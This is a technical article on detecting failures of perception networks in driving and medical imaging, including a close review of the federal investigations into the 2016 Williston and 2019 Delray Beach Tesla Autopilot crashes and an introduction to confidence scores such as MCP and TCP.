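# Detecting the failures of vision networks in safety-critical use, and the 2016 Tesla Autopilot crash

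## What perception networks do and how they fail

A perception network is a neural network that turns data from a camera or another sensor into descriptions of what is there, such as a truck forty metres ahead, a pedestrian at the kerb, or a malignant mole. Driver-assistance systems use these descriptions to brake and steer, and medical software uses them to grade scans. Wrong descriptions often look just like correct ones. Failure detection means deciding at run time whether the network's output for the current input is wrong. Many papers call this failure prediction, although any error has already happened by then.

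The standard example in machine-learning papers is a fatal Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016. The papers attribute it to the car's vision system mistaking a white trailer for bright sky, but the official record describes the crash differently. Researchers use the example to show how an error in one part of a system affects the rest. *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, by McAllister, Gal and colleagues, divides a self-driving car's software into a perception layer, a prediction layer that anticipates what other road users will do, and a decision layer that uses those predictions to steer and brake. Each layer works from the output of the one before it. In the paper's hypothetical example, a self-driving car approaches a junction where an oncoming car is about to turn across its path. The perception layer detects the oncoming car but misses its flashing indicator.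 If it passes on only labels, the prediction layer has no reason to expect a turn. If it passes on probabilities, including some chance that the indicator is flashing, the later layers can calculate the risk of a collision and slow the car down.

Such a number is a confidence score. It applies to one output and should be lower when that output is wrong. Whether it is lower depends partly on how the network produces the score.

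### From raw scores to probabilities

The simplest perception network is an image classifier, which takes a whole image and picks one class from a fixed list. Its last layer computes a raw score, called a logit, for every class. A function called softmax then converts the scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. With K classes and scores z_1 to z_K, the probability of class k is

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

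Take a classifier with only three classes, and an image for which the last layer gives the scores 2, 1 and 0:

| Class | Score z | exp(z) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| Car | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| Bicycle | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The network outputs "truck" with a probability of 0.67. This probability is the maximum class probability (MCP), the simplest confidence score. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call it the maximum softmax probability in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*.

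The formula cannot give the answer "none of these". Only the differences between the scores count, so an image with very low scores of −8, −9 and −10 gets exactly the same three probabilities as one with 2, 1 and 0, and is still classified as a truck at 0.67. Doubling the scores from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0 keeps the classes in the same order but raises the truck's probability to 0.87. A high MCP can therefore mean that the image is clear, or merely that training has pushed the scores far apart.

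In practice the MCP tends to be too high. Zhu and colleagues describe modern networks as generally overconfident when they are wrong, both on misclassified images from the training classes and on images from classes absent from the training data. Corbière's doctoral thesis, *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022), illustrates this with a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The classifier labelled both a cat on a chair and an image from a dataset of house numbers as birds. Both errors received a higher MCP than a correct prediction shown beside them, so MCP can rank wrong predictions above correct ones. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often this happens.

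### How a detector finds objects and loses them

A car uses an object detector to locate and identify the things around it. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) describes the detector's output as a list of boxes drawn tightly around objects, each with a class label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The detector produces many more boxes than it reports, and it discards those that score below a confidence threshold set by engineers.

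Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, follow an object through the two common designs of the time. The steps are roughly these:

1. The network extracts visual features from the pixels.
2. It proposes regions that may contain an object. Faster R-CNN, a detector with a separate stage for this job, keeps 1,000 proposals for an image of 640 by 480 pixels. RetinaNet has no such stage and treats all 163,206 boxes of a fixed grid as proposals.
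3. For each proposal, one component adjusts the edges of the box and another scores every target class plus a class called "background", which stands for everything outside the list. A proposal becomes a detection only if some target class scores above the threshold, which Miller and colleagues set at 0.3.
4. Where several boxes with the same label overlap heavily, the detector keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes the rest.

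The detector can lose an object at almost any stage. The proposals may not cover it, or the adjustment may shift a good box off it. The classifier may score it as another target class or as background. The last step may delete a well-placed box and keep a badly placed one with a higher score. Miller and colleagues counted these failures on COCO, a standard benchmark of everyday photographs. Faster R-CNN missed 28.8% of the 36,335 objects and RetinaNet missed 32.7%. An object counted as found if the detector gave it the right label and a box whose overlap with the true box was at least half of their combined area. In most of the misses (58% for Faster R-CNN and 78% for RetinaNet), the detector had a box in the right place but discarded it as background.

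Those rates come from old detectors run on web photographs and should not be applied to a car. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) gives a more relevant figure. It tested a detector called CenterPoint on recordings from a car's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. It considered only the corridor in front of the car, 50 metres long and 5.5 metres to either side. The detector missed at least one road user there in 918 of 6,019 test frames, about 15%. A road user also counted as missed if the detector drew its box more than three metres out of place.

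Lowering the threshold recovers some missed objects but also produces more false alarms, where the network draws a box around nothing. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), a study of pedestrian detection in bad weather, found false pedestrian detections with scores as high as 0.8. A threshold high enough to remove those would also discard every real pedestrian detected with a lower score.

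### Five kinds of failure

In a wrong-class failure, the network locates an object correctly but mislabels it. Before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, its system labelled the woman first an unknown object, then a vehicle, then the bicycle she was pushing, according to Corbière's account of the US National Transportation Safety Board report. In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) show that a classifier of lung nodules on CT scans fails when a malignant nodule is larger and darker, with a less cohesive outline, like the benign ones in the data. A wrong class always comes with a score, but the score helps reveal the error only if it is low enough to attract attention. In the Uber case, the changing label was another sign of the error.

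A missed object is harder to catch because the detector draws no box, which leaves nothing to score. The planning software then receives the same output as it would for an empty road. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019), in *Did You Miss the Sign?*, work on traffic signs that a detector has wrongly discarded, and Yatbaz and colleagues mention the pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked vehicle. The medical counterpart would be a detector that reads a chest scan and draws no box around a small nodule.

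Yatbaz and colleagues tested whether the scores of detected objects can reveal that a detector missed another object in the same frame. They took the highest detection score in each frame and treated a low value as a sign of a miss. The method reached an AUROC of 0.436, where 1 means that every frame with a miss ranks as more suspicious than every frame without one, and 0.5 is chance. They think it did worse than chance because frames with misses tend to contain more objects, and more objects make a high top score more likely. The detector's internal values can still contain evidence of a missed object. Miller and colleagues found that when the classifier in Faster R-CNN classified an object as background, the proposal stage had reliably marked that region as a likely object. A monitor can use this evidence only if it has access to the detector's internal values.

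Some objects belong to none of the classes in the training data, such as the rickshaw in Corbière's driving example. A classifier must divide its probability among the classes it has, so it labels the rickshaw a car or a bicycle, with a score that may be high or low. A detector can also treat the rickshaw as background, in which case it misses the object and gives it no score. In medicine, the unfamiliar thing is often a new variety within an existing class. Bungert and colleagues trained a classifier to separate benign from malignant skin lesions but held back certain subtypes, including actinic keratosis, which they counted as malignant. The classifier could still label actinic keratosis correctly as malignant, but nothing in its training had linked that label to lesions of that appearance.

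Degraded sensor input is the easiest failure to imagine. A car's camera may have sun glare or raindrops on the lens, and a clinic's scan or photograph may have the wrong brightness. Because the damage is in the input itself, a fairly simple check on exposure or blur could detect it without using the network. Without that check, the failure can do harm. When Bungert and colleagues brightened a photograph of a malignant skin lesion, the skin looked lighter and smoother, and the classifier labeled the lesion benign.

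Finally, a network can fail when it is used outside the conditions it was designed for. For vehicles, the engineering body SAE International calls these conditions the operational design domain (ODD). Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the ODD as the operating conditions for which engineers specifically designed a system, including limits of place, time of day, weather, traffic and road features. One of its examples is a feature that works only on controlled-access freeways, in slow traffic, in fair weather and on well-kept roads with good lane markings. A car that leaves such a road with the feature still on is outside the ODD. A diagnostic network is, in effect, also outside its ODD if a hospital uses it with a different scanner or imaging protocol from those used to produce its training data.

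A network used outside its intended conditions may still work well, but nobody has tested it there, so there is no evidence that its errors are rare. Software can often detect these conditions without the image, by checking the car's position on a map, the time, or the scanner's model number. Some conditions are harder to check. SAE International describes a highway feature that needs visible lane lines and reaches a stretch where the paint has worn away. The feature can bridge a short gap by other means, such as a digital map or the vehicle ahead, but after a longer gap it has to prompt the person in the car to take over.

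The five kinds overlap. For example, snow can cover a camera lens, hide the lane lines and put the car outside its ODD at the same time.

### Uncertainty, shift and silence

Researchers sort the causes of error into two types of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the input, and McAllister and colleagues give the examples of an overexposed image and a featureless wall. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data can reduce it. Corbière's example is a snowy Russian road for a network trained on data from California. He also compares the two types using weather forecasts. A forecaster who is quite certain that the chance of rain is 50% faces aleatoric uncertainty, while one who estimates 20% but distrusts that estimate because she has little data faces epistemic uncertainty.

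The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Collecting more snowy images should help with snow, but more overexposed images will not restore the detail missing from a particular overexposed frame. A second sensor might supply that detail, and Corbière suggests relying more on active sensors such as radar or lidar when the camera is uncertain at night. A softmax output does not show which problem is present. An even split between car and truck may result from a blurred image or from a vehicle unlike anything in the training set.

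Epistemic uncertainty should be high under distribution shift, when the data a model receives in use differ from its training data. Bungert and colleagues distinguish three forms in medicine: corruption shift, where the images are damaged; manifestation shift, where a disease takes a form missing from the training data; and acquisition shift, where the images come from another site with different scanners and protocols. They ranked test images by confidence score, withdrew the least confident ones step by step, and averaged the error rate over the steps. For skin lesions, with MCP as the score, this average was 0.5% without any shift, 0.9% with damaged images, 0.8% with images from a new clinic, and 49% with lesion subtypes held back from training. In this experiment, unfamiliar subtypes therefore caused far more errors than damaged images did, and the confidence score did almost nothing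 to limit them. The gap was much narrower for lung nodules in the same study, at 8% with damaged images and 12% with unfamiliar kinds of nodule. For microscope pictures of cells, image damage raised the average from 13% to 56%.

A silent failure is a wrong or missing output that comes with no warning. For Bungert and colleagues, who study classifiers, a failure is silent when the prediction is wrong and its confidence score is also high. Yatbaz and colleagues count a missed object as a silent failure by itself. Silent failures can occur even when a network is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches its actual success rate. Such a network is right on exactly 95% of the images to which it gives a probability of 95%. It is still wrong on one in twenty of them, and it gives those the same 95% as the other nineteen.

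### Who has to watch the road

The consequences of a silent failure depend on whether a person is watching. For cars, SAE International's six levels of driving automation specify who must watch. Each level describes a feature while it is switched on, so one car can have features at several levels.

| Level | Who watches the road | Who takes over when the system cannot cope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | The driver, even if the system steers and controls the speed | The driver |
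| 3 | The system, within its ODD | A person in readiness, when the system asks |
| 4 | The system, within its ODD | The system |
| 5 | The system, everywhere a person could drive | The system |

The duties follow from the system's design, not from what people do, so a driver who stops watching at Level 1 or 2 still has the driver's role. The standard requires systems at Levels 3 and 4 to check that they are inside their ODD and to refuse to run outside it, but it does not require this at Levels 1 and 2. Automatic emergency braking (AEB), in which the car brakes by itself when it predicts a collision, is not on the scale because it acts only for a moment and does not change the driver's role.

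Level 3 poses a particular problem for failure detection. The person may look away from the road and has to respond when the system issues a request or when something on the car has obviously broken. If the network misses an object without any sign of error, the system won't issue a request. At Level 2, the driver is supposed to be watching the road and could notice the object.

Carmakers have recently been moving back towards Level 2, mainly for commercial reasons. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series this year, and the analysts expect Mercedes-Benz to do the same in two of its models. They cite high cost, weak demand, slow regulation and the maker's liability while a Level 3 system is driving. The "Level 2+" systems spreading in their place allow hands-free driving in some markets,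 but the driver always remains responsible.

### What makes a use safety-critical

How much harm a vision network's errors can do depends on where the network is used. If it files a truck under "cars" in a photo album, the mistake is an annoyance, but if the same network makes a car brake too late for a truck, the mistake could kill someone.

Time also matters. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a stopped car ahead. The detector feeds a tracker, which carries known objects over from frame to frame, so a single miss does no harm. After nine misses in a row the tracker loses the stopped car, and five more lead to a crash. At ten frames a second, for example, these 14 misses take 1.4 seconds. A warning in the last half second is of little use to a person who has to look up first. Medical images usually allow more time, and *Failure Detection in Medical Image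 Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) describes the natural response, which is to refer the doubtful case to a human assessor.

People can correct a network's errors only if they check its output and can notice the errors. *Failing to Learn* (2017) points out that people riding in test vehicles find false alarms easily, because the car stops or swerves for an object that isn't there. They are less likely to flag missed objects, which the paper reports were much more numerous in the detectors of that time. A dermatologist who looks at every lesion can overrule a network on any of them. But if the clinic uses the network to choose which lesions she looks at, she may never see a malignant one that it classifies as benign.

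## What the record shows about the 2016 Tesla crash

Two US federal agencies investigated the crash near Williston. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened a defect investigation on 28 June 2016 and closed it on 19 January 2017. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that looks for the causes of accidents and recommends changes, adopted its report on 12 September 2017. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017) covers whether the car's braking and Autopilot systems were defective. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) covers why the crash happened and is the source of most of the known facts about the drive.

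### The drive and the collision

The driver, a 40-year-old man, left a job in Cedar Key, Florida, at 3:55 p.m. on Saturday 7 May in a 2015 Tesla Model S. The trip lasted 41 minutes, and Autopilot was active for 37 of them. Autopilot combined cruise control, which held a set speed and slowed for vehicles ahead, with steering that kept the car in its lane. This combination made it a Level 2 system, which meant the driver still had to watch the road.

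The car estimated whether the driver was doing that job by measuring the turning force, or torque, on the steering wheel. It could detect the weight of resting hands. While Autopilot was active, it detected his hands seven times, for 25 seconds in total, and the longest period without detecting them was nearly six minutes. The dashboard displayed an instruction to hold the wheel seven times, and six of those times the car then sounded a chime. It never reached the second, louder chime. In this version of the software, a driver could restart the warning sequence any number of times by touching the wheel.

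The driver's last recorded action came 1 minute 51 seconds before the impact, when he raised the set speed to 74 mph (119 km/h) on US Highway 27A, where the limit was 65 mph. An oncoming truck pulling a refrigerated trailer turned left across his lanes towards a side road. The car hit the right side of the trailer at 74 mph and passed underneath. The impact sheared off the car's roof and killed him. The car ran on for about 910 feet (277 metres), through two wire fences and into a utility pole. Neither the driver nor the car had braked or steered away. The forward collision warning and the automatic emergency braking (AEB) were both on, but neither activated.

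Both drivers had time to prevent the crash. The road crested 1,132 feet (345 metres) before the point of impact, and at 74 mph a car covers that distance in 10.4 seconds. The NTSB treats this as the most time the two drivers could have had to see each other and respond. The truck blocked the road for only part of that time, because a motorist behind the truck saw the Tesla come over the crest before the truck began its turn. From its own reconstruction, NHTSA estimated that the truck should have been visible to the Tesla driver for at least seven seconds. An attentive driver could have stopped in that time, because a car at that speed travels about 230 metres in seven seconds and can stop in about 80 metres if it brakes at, for example, 7 metres per second squared.

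The weather was clear and the sun was high, behind the Tesla. The motorist behind the truck told investigators that sun glare was not a problem. He was driving west, roughly towards the sun, so he was more exposed to glare than the Tesla's driver or camera. But his evidence doesn't settle whether the white trailer stood out from the sky behind it. Two surfaces can look alike without glare, and the sun behind the Tesla would have lit the side of the trailer facing the car.

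A picture from the car's camera might have answered the question, but the images investigators recovered from the car's memory card came from an unrelated event before the crash. The card also held readings of 53 variables, but only Tesla had the software to retrieve them, so the NTSB had to rely on the company to extract and interpret the data. The NTSB concluded that nobody could independently check such data without the manufacturer's involvement. The truck's engine computer didn't help either, because some of its data from the time of the collision became unavailable when the truck moved under its own power the next day.

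### Competing accounts of why the car did not brake

Investigators found no record that the car's systems had identified the truck as a moving hazard or a stationary object. Tesla, its supplier and the two agencies explained this differently over the next fifteen months. The Next Web (2016) carried Tesla's first account on the day Tesla published it. A day later, *Autopilot Never Designed to Avoid Scenario of Fatal Accident* (Crowe, 2016) reported a statement from Mobileye, the Israeli supplier of the car's vision technology. Tesla's reply appears in Electrek's *Tesla elaborates on Autopilot’s automatic emergency braking capacity over Mobileye’s system*.

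| Date | Who | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2016 | Tesla | Neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the trailer's white side against a brightly lit sky |
| By 1 July 2016 | Mobileye | AEB of that generation was for rear-end collisions, not for vehicles crossing from the side |
| Early July 2016 | Tesla, replying to Mobileye | The trailer's high, white side, together with a radar return like that of an overhead sign, kept the brakes from firing |
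| 19 January 2017 | NHTSA | The side of a trailer was not a "true" target for the vision system, and camera and radar had to agree before the car braked |
| 12 September 2017 | NTSB | The system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck" |

Tesla and Mobileye disagreed about what the car should have been able to do. Mobileye said that automatic emergency braking (AEB) was not meant to handle a crossing truck, and that its own systems would detect vehicles turning across a car's path starting in 2018. Tesla replied that it had designed Autopilot itself, using Mobileye's components among many others. It said that since January 2016, Autopilot had braked for anything that interrupted the "ground plane" (the flat road surface) ahead, as long as the radar signal was consistent. By Tesla's account, the car could in principle have braked for a crossing truck, but did not brake for this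 one because of its height, colour and radar return.

The agencies' descriptions of the car are consistent with parts of both accounts, because the car had two ways of deciding to brake. Ordinarily, it first had to recognise a vehicle. NHTSA explains that the camera system ran on a Mobileye chip, the EyeQ3, which classified targets using a large set of images of the backs of vehicles. The radar looked for vehicles moving in the same direction as the Tesla. A trailer seen from the side and moving across the road fit neither description. NHTSA adds that complex or unusual shapes could delay or prevent vehicle recognition.

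According to the NTSB, when the cruise control was on, AEB could also respond to an object that the camera detected in the car's path but could not classify, provided that the radar detected it too. Requiring both sensors to detect the object avoids some needless braking, but a miss by either sensor prevents this response even when the other has correctly detected the object.

Tesla's overhead-sign explanation fits this second route. Signs above a road also reflect radar, and a car must not brake for every one it drives under. Tesla did not explain what the trailer's height and colour had to do with the camera. The road may have appeared to the camera to continue unbroken beneath the trailer, in which case the height would have mattered more than the colour. Neither agency confirmed the overhead-sign explanation, and Tesla gave no radar readings with its statement.

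The evidence for the design limits is better. Shortly after the crash, NHTSA tested another 2015 Model S and a Mercedes C300 on a track. Both cars avoided a collision in most tests where they approached a vehicle from behind, but neither responded effectively to a realistic dummy vehicle that crossed or turned across its path. NHTSA also asked a dozen carmakers and several suppliers about their products, and none indicated that it had designed automatic emergency braking for crossing collisions in any car up to model year 2016.

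Engineers had known about this gap for years. In a research project that ended in 2011, carmakers working with NHTSA found that automatic brakes could not respond reliably to crossing vehicles. The target was in the sensors' field of view so briefly that the system usually recognised it very late or not at all. The carmakers also warned that trying to brake for crossing vehicles could cause more false alarms.

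Given these results, the Tesla would probably have failed to brake for a crossing truck of any colour. NHTSA did not attribute the misses on the track to colour or light, and a car from another maker also missed the dummy.

### How the trailer became "sky" in machine-learning papers

McAllister and colleagues give a different account, in which a perception component confused the white side of a trailer with bright sky and passed the error to the car's motion planning, resulting in the first death involving an assisted driving system. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, make nearly the same claim in their opening paragraph, and suggest that the system might have avoided disaster if it could have assigned a high uncertainty to its error. Kendall and Gal also worked on the first paper, so the two papers do not independently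 confirm each other.

McAllister and colleagues cite NHTSA's investigation for the claim, but the investigation does not support it. NHTSA mentions neither the sky nor glare, and it does not give the colour of the trailer. It describes the day as clear and the road as dry. The only object it describes as white is a steering-wheel icon on the Tesla's dashboard. The closest passage is the footnote about "true" targets, which concerns the side of the truck and its direction of travel. That footnote describes how the system worked in general, and NHTSA does not claim to know what the camera or the network computed that afternoon. The NTSB does not support the claim either, since it mentions the sky only to say where the sun was.

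The detail about the bright sky comes from Tesla, which wrote in a statement reprinted by Traffic Technology Today that neither the driver nor Autopilot noticed the trailer's white side "against a brightly lit sky". That sentence uses the same verb for the driver and the computer, and it does not explain how the computer failed.

DW's *Tesla admits first self-driving auto fatality* (2016) reported on 1 July that the camera had failed to distinguish the trailer from the sky, and attributed this explanation to a written statement from Tesla. WRAL TechWire used similar words in an early report but attributed them to the government as well as to Tesla. However, in the preliminary account that Crowe reported, NHTSA said only that a truck had turned left in front of the Tesla and the car had failed to brake.

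Other versions stayed closer to the original. Fortune's *Regulators examine a fatal crash with Tesla's Autopilot* (2016) did not mention the sky and reported that neither the software nor the driver detected the white trailer. John Thune, who chaired the US Senate's commerce committee, wrote to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, asking for a briefing by 29 July. His letter, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Thune Seeks Answers from Elon Musk on Autopilot Technology* (2016), repeats the sentence about the sky but attributes it to Tesla.

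It's not clear which of these versions the researchers had read, but their papers made more specific claims than Tesla's statement did. Tesla said the trailer went unnoticed. "Failed to distinguish" gives poor contrast as the reason. "Confused with bright sky" implies that the network gave a definite wrong answer.

A wrong label and a missed object are different problems for failure detection. Semantic segmentation networks assign a class to every pixel of an image. McAllister and colleagues illustrate their proposals with one whose classes include road, trees, buildings and sky. Such a network can label a trailer as sky, and it gives that label a score. The system that NHTSA describes was meant to detect vehicles to brake for, and NHTSA does not describe any class for sky. If that system found no vehicle, it missed the trailer, which may have left nothing to score.

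The evidence supports a narrower account than the one in the papers. The car's systems did not register the truck. They were built for traffic moving in the same direction, and another Model S failed a track test with a crossing vehicle. Poor contrast may also have contributed. No surviving image shows the trailer, and neither agency reported that the network mistook it for sky. Still, a camera could plausibly have difficulty with a white surface against a bright sky, and Tesla may have had unpublished information. A paper that uses the bright-sky explanation should attribute it to Tesla's statement of June 2016, not to NHTSA.

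### The NTSB's probable cause and recommendations

The NTSB concluded that the crash happened because the truck driver failed to yield the right of way and the car driver was inattentive, which it attributed to his relying too much on the automation. It listed Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because the design let him disengage from driving for long periods and use the system against Tesla's guidance and warnings. The car's failure to detect the truck appears only among the findings, not the causes, because the driver is responsible for watching the road at Level 2.

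No one knows why the Tesla driver wasn't watching the road. Crowe relayed an Associated Press report in which the truck driver claimed that a Harry Potter film had been playing in the car, but the AP had not confirmed this. The NTSB found no evidence that the Tesla driver was using any of his devices, although damage made the results for his phone and one laptop inconclusive. Tests found no alcohol or other drugs in his blood. The truck driver had used marijuana at some point before the crash, but investigators could not determine whether it had impaired him.

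One group of recommendations concerns operating limits. Tesla's manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, where traffic enters and leaves by ramps and nothing crosses. US-27A has junctions and private driveways, but the software classed it as a "preferred" road and would have allowed speeds of up to 90 mph there. Earlier in the trip, the driver had used the cruise control on an undivided two-lane road that the software did not class as preferred. The software limited his speed there but did not switch off.

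The car was outside its operational design domain (ODD), and the software could have determined this from satellite positioning and map data without the perception network having to detect its own failure. The NTSB recommended that makers of Level 2 systems add safeguards to keep those systems within the conditions they were designed for. It asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that the makers had done so.

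A second recommendation concerns driver monitoring. Driving is a visual task, and a person can touch the wheel without looking at the road. The NTSB therefore called steering-wheel torque a poor substitute for measuring attention, and asked manufacturers to find more effective ways to sense whether a driver is engaged and to warn one who isn't. Some alternatives already existed, such as Cadillac's Super Cruise, which had a small infrared camera on the steering column that followed the position of the driver's head.

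By then Tesla had changed Autopilot. An update in September 2016 shortened the time drivers could keep their hands off the wheel before a warning, and locked out drivers who received three warnings. Drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings.

The NTSB also made recommendations because the car's data was hard to read. It wanted the US Department of Transportation to define what an automated car must record about a crash, including whether the system or the driver was in control. It wanted manufacturers to report crashes, incidents and the miles driven with such systems on. It also repeated an older call for vehicles to broadcast their position and speed to one another by radio, so that a car could detect a crossing truck without recognising it in an image.

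Christopher Hart, a member of the board, added a statement that the chairman joined. He argued that carmakers had introduced automation "because we can", without enough thought for the people using it. Few owners read the manual, he wrote, and those who do may not remember it. He found the manual's advice to use the system on highways ambiguous, since US-27A is arguably a highway, and said the name Autopilot could lead people to think they don't need to pay attention. Hart also objected to the system stopping the car in its lane when a driver ignores every warning, because a stopped car on a fast road can cause serious collisions.

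### Why NHTSA found no defect

NHTSA's investigation covered 43,781 Tesla cars of model years 2014 to 2016 and identified no defect in the design or performance of AEB or Autopilot. NHTSA judged the systems against their intended function and the rest of the industry. By that standard, a car that doesn't brake for a crossing truck is working normally, because no AEB system on sale at the time was expected to handle crossing collisions. The finding is therefore weak evidence about whether the cars could detect obstacles well enough for the way people were using them. NHTSA added that closing the investigation did not mean that no defect existed, and that it could act later.

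NHTSA also considered how drivers might misuse Autopilot. Under US law, a risk from reasonably foreseeable misuse may count as a safety defect. NHTSA thought that distraction lasting more than seven seconds, which appears to have happened at Williston, was uncommon but foreseeable. It ordered Tesla to explain what kinds of misuse the company had considered. Tesla's engineers had thought about drivers who stop paying attention, fall asleep or become incapacitated, and NHTSA accepted that the company's safeguards appeared to deal with the unreasonable risk from misuse.

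Eight months later the NTSB judged the monitoring on the crashed car ineffective. The agencies' conclusions differed partly because NHTSA took account of the September 2016 update, while the NTSB assessed the system the driver had used. But they also disagreed about how far a carmaker can rely on warnings. NHTSA placed more weight on instructions and alerts, while the NTSB wanted the software designed so that it would not run on unsuitable roads.

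NHTSA also calculated that Tesla's rate of crashes with airbag deployment fell by almost 40% after the cars received automatic steering. The figure includes all miles driven before and after the installation, whether or not Autopilot was on. It can't show how safe the cars were while Autopilot was steering, or whether they could detect a crossing truck.

### The Delray Beach crash of 2019

Nearly three years after the Williston crash, another Tesla drove under a trailer in Florida. The NTSB's brief report of January 2020, *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, covers this crash, which happened at Delray Beach on 1 March 2019. A truck pulled out of a farm driveway without fully stopping at the stop sign and crossed US Highway 441 at about 11 mph. A 2018 Model 3 on Autopilot hit the side of its trailer at 69 mph in a 55 mph zone. The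 impact sheared off the car's roof and killed the driver. As at Williston, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away, and the collision warning and AEB did not activate.

This crash happened at 6:17 a.m., 27 minutes before sunrise, so there was no bright sky. It shows that a Tesla could miss a crossing trailer without one, though it does not rule out a contrast problem at Williston. The Model 3 was also a newer car with eight cameras, so the weakness was not confined to one vehicle or one set of equipment.

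The evidence from this crash was also better than the evidence from Williston. Tesla gave the NTSB about six seconds of forward-camera video that shows the truck crossing ahead of the car. The company reported that the vision system "did not consistently detect and track the truck as an object or threat". The word "consistently" suggests that the camera system may have detected the truck in some frames and lost it in others. No camera detection ever matched the radar data, and AEB could not start without a match. At Williston, investigators found no sign of a detection. Tesla also told the NTSB that it had not designed the collision warning and AEB to respond to crossing traffic or to prevent crashes at high speed.

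The driver switched on the automatic steering 9.9 seconds before the impact, which left too little time for the car's monitoring system to warn him. The car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds, but at that speed the first warning would have come after about 25 seconds, by which time the car would have travelled more than 2,500 feet (760 metres). The road was again outside the conditions in Tesla's manual, with 34 side roads and driveways in the five miles around the crash.

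The NTSB used the case to report on responses to its earlier recommendations. Five other carmakers had described how they were responding to the recommendations on operating limits and driver monitoring. Tesla had sent no official response, although it had shown the NTSB how it had changed the timing of its warnings. During the investigation of another fatal crash, in Mountain View, California, Tesla argued that ODD limits do not apply to Level 2 systems because the driver decides where to use them. NHTSA told the NTSB that it had no plans to develop a method for verifying such limits and would act if it found a defect.

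The NTSB held Autopilot's design partly responsible for the driver's overreliance in the Williston crash. For the Delray Beach crash, it again named the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's overreliance on automation as causes. It also listed as contributing factors Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, and NHTSA's failure to develop a way to check that carmakers impose such limits.

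## How a network's confidence is estimated

Kendall and Gal argued that the Williston crash might have been prevented if the system had assigned high uncertainty to its wrong output. A standard network doesn't compute a separate measure of uncertainty, so researchers have devised several ways to obtain one. The methods that need the least computation reuse the probabilities that the network already produces. Others need a second network, dozens of repeated runs, or stored statistics about the training data. Most of these methods date from 2016 to 2019, and their inventors tested them mainly on image classifiers.

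### Maximum class probability

The MCP is the largest of the softmax probabilities:

MCP(x) = max_k P(Y = k | x)

Here x is the image and P(Y = k | x) is the probability that the network gives to class k. With K classes, the MCP lies between 1/K and 1. It adds nothing to the run time because the network already computes the probabilities. It works best on images that fall between two known classes, such as a blurred vehicle that could be a car or a truck.

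The MCP stays high on many errors partly because it is defined as the probability of the class the network chooses, which is always the highest one, even when the choice is wrong. Training adds to the problem. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class. This loss keeps falling as p approaches 1, so training keeps pushing the scores apart long after the network classifies nearly every training image correctly. The scores then tend to be far apart on new images too, including those the network gets wrong.

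Engineers can lower the maximum class probability (MCP) by dividing all the logits by a constant greater than 1, a correction called temperature scaling. In Corbière's thesis, the MCPs of correct and wrong predictions still overlapped heavily after this correction.

Some of the MCP's weakness comes from rounding. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that computers store probabilities with limited precision, so a value such as 0.99999999 becomes exactly 1. Images that tie at 1 can't be ranked. For one modern classifier on CIFAR-10, rounding affected 82% of the predictions at the standard 32-bit precision and 2% at 64 bits. Switching to 64 bits, without changing the network, raised the AUROC for distinguishing correct and incorrect predictions from 0.86 to 0.95.

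Another common score is the entropy of the probabilities:

H(p) = −(p_1 log p_1 + … + p_K log p_K)

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same share. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, object that entropy doesn't depend on which class is correct. If a network gives two classes 0.65 and 0.35, the entropy is the same whichever class is the true one. But the objection applies equally to the MCP, which is 0.65 in both cases. A score needs information that the probabilities don't contain to tell the two cases apart.

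### True class probability

Corbière and colleagues proposed the true class probability (TCP) as a better target. It is the probability that the network gives to the correct class, y*:

TCP(x, y*) = P(Y = y* | x)

The TCP equals the MCP when the prediction is correct, and is lower, often close to zero, when the prediction is wrong.

For example, a three-class classifier might give a picture of a trailer probabilities of 0.60 for sky, 0.30 for trailer and 0.10 for sign. It would output "sky" with a maximum class probability (MCP) of 0.60, which looks moderately confident, but the true class is trailer, so the true class probability (TCP) would be only 0.30.

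Two guarantees follow from the definition:

- If the TCP is above 1/2, the prediction is right. The other classes share less than half of the probability, so none of them can beat the correct class.
- If the TCP is below 1/K, the prediction is wrong. The other K − 1 classes share more than (K − 1)/K, so at least one of them has more than 1/K and beats the correct class.

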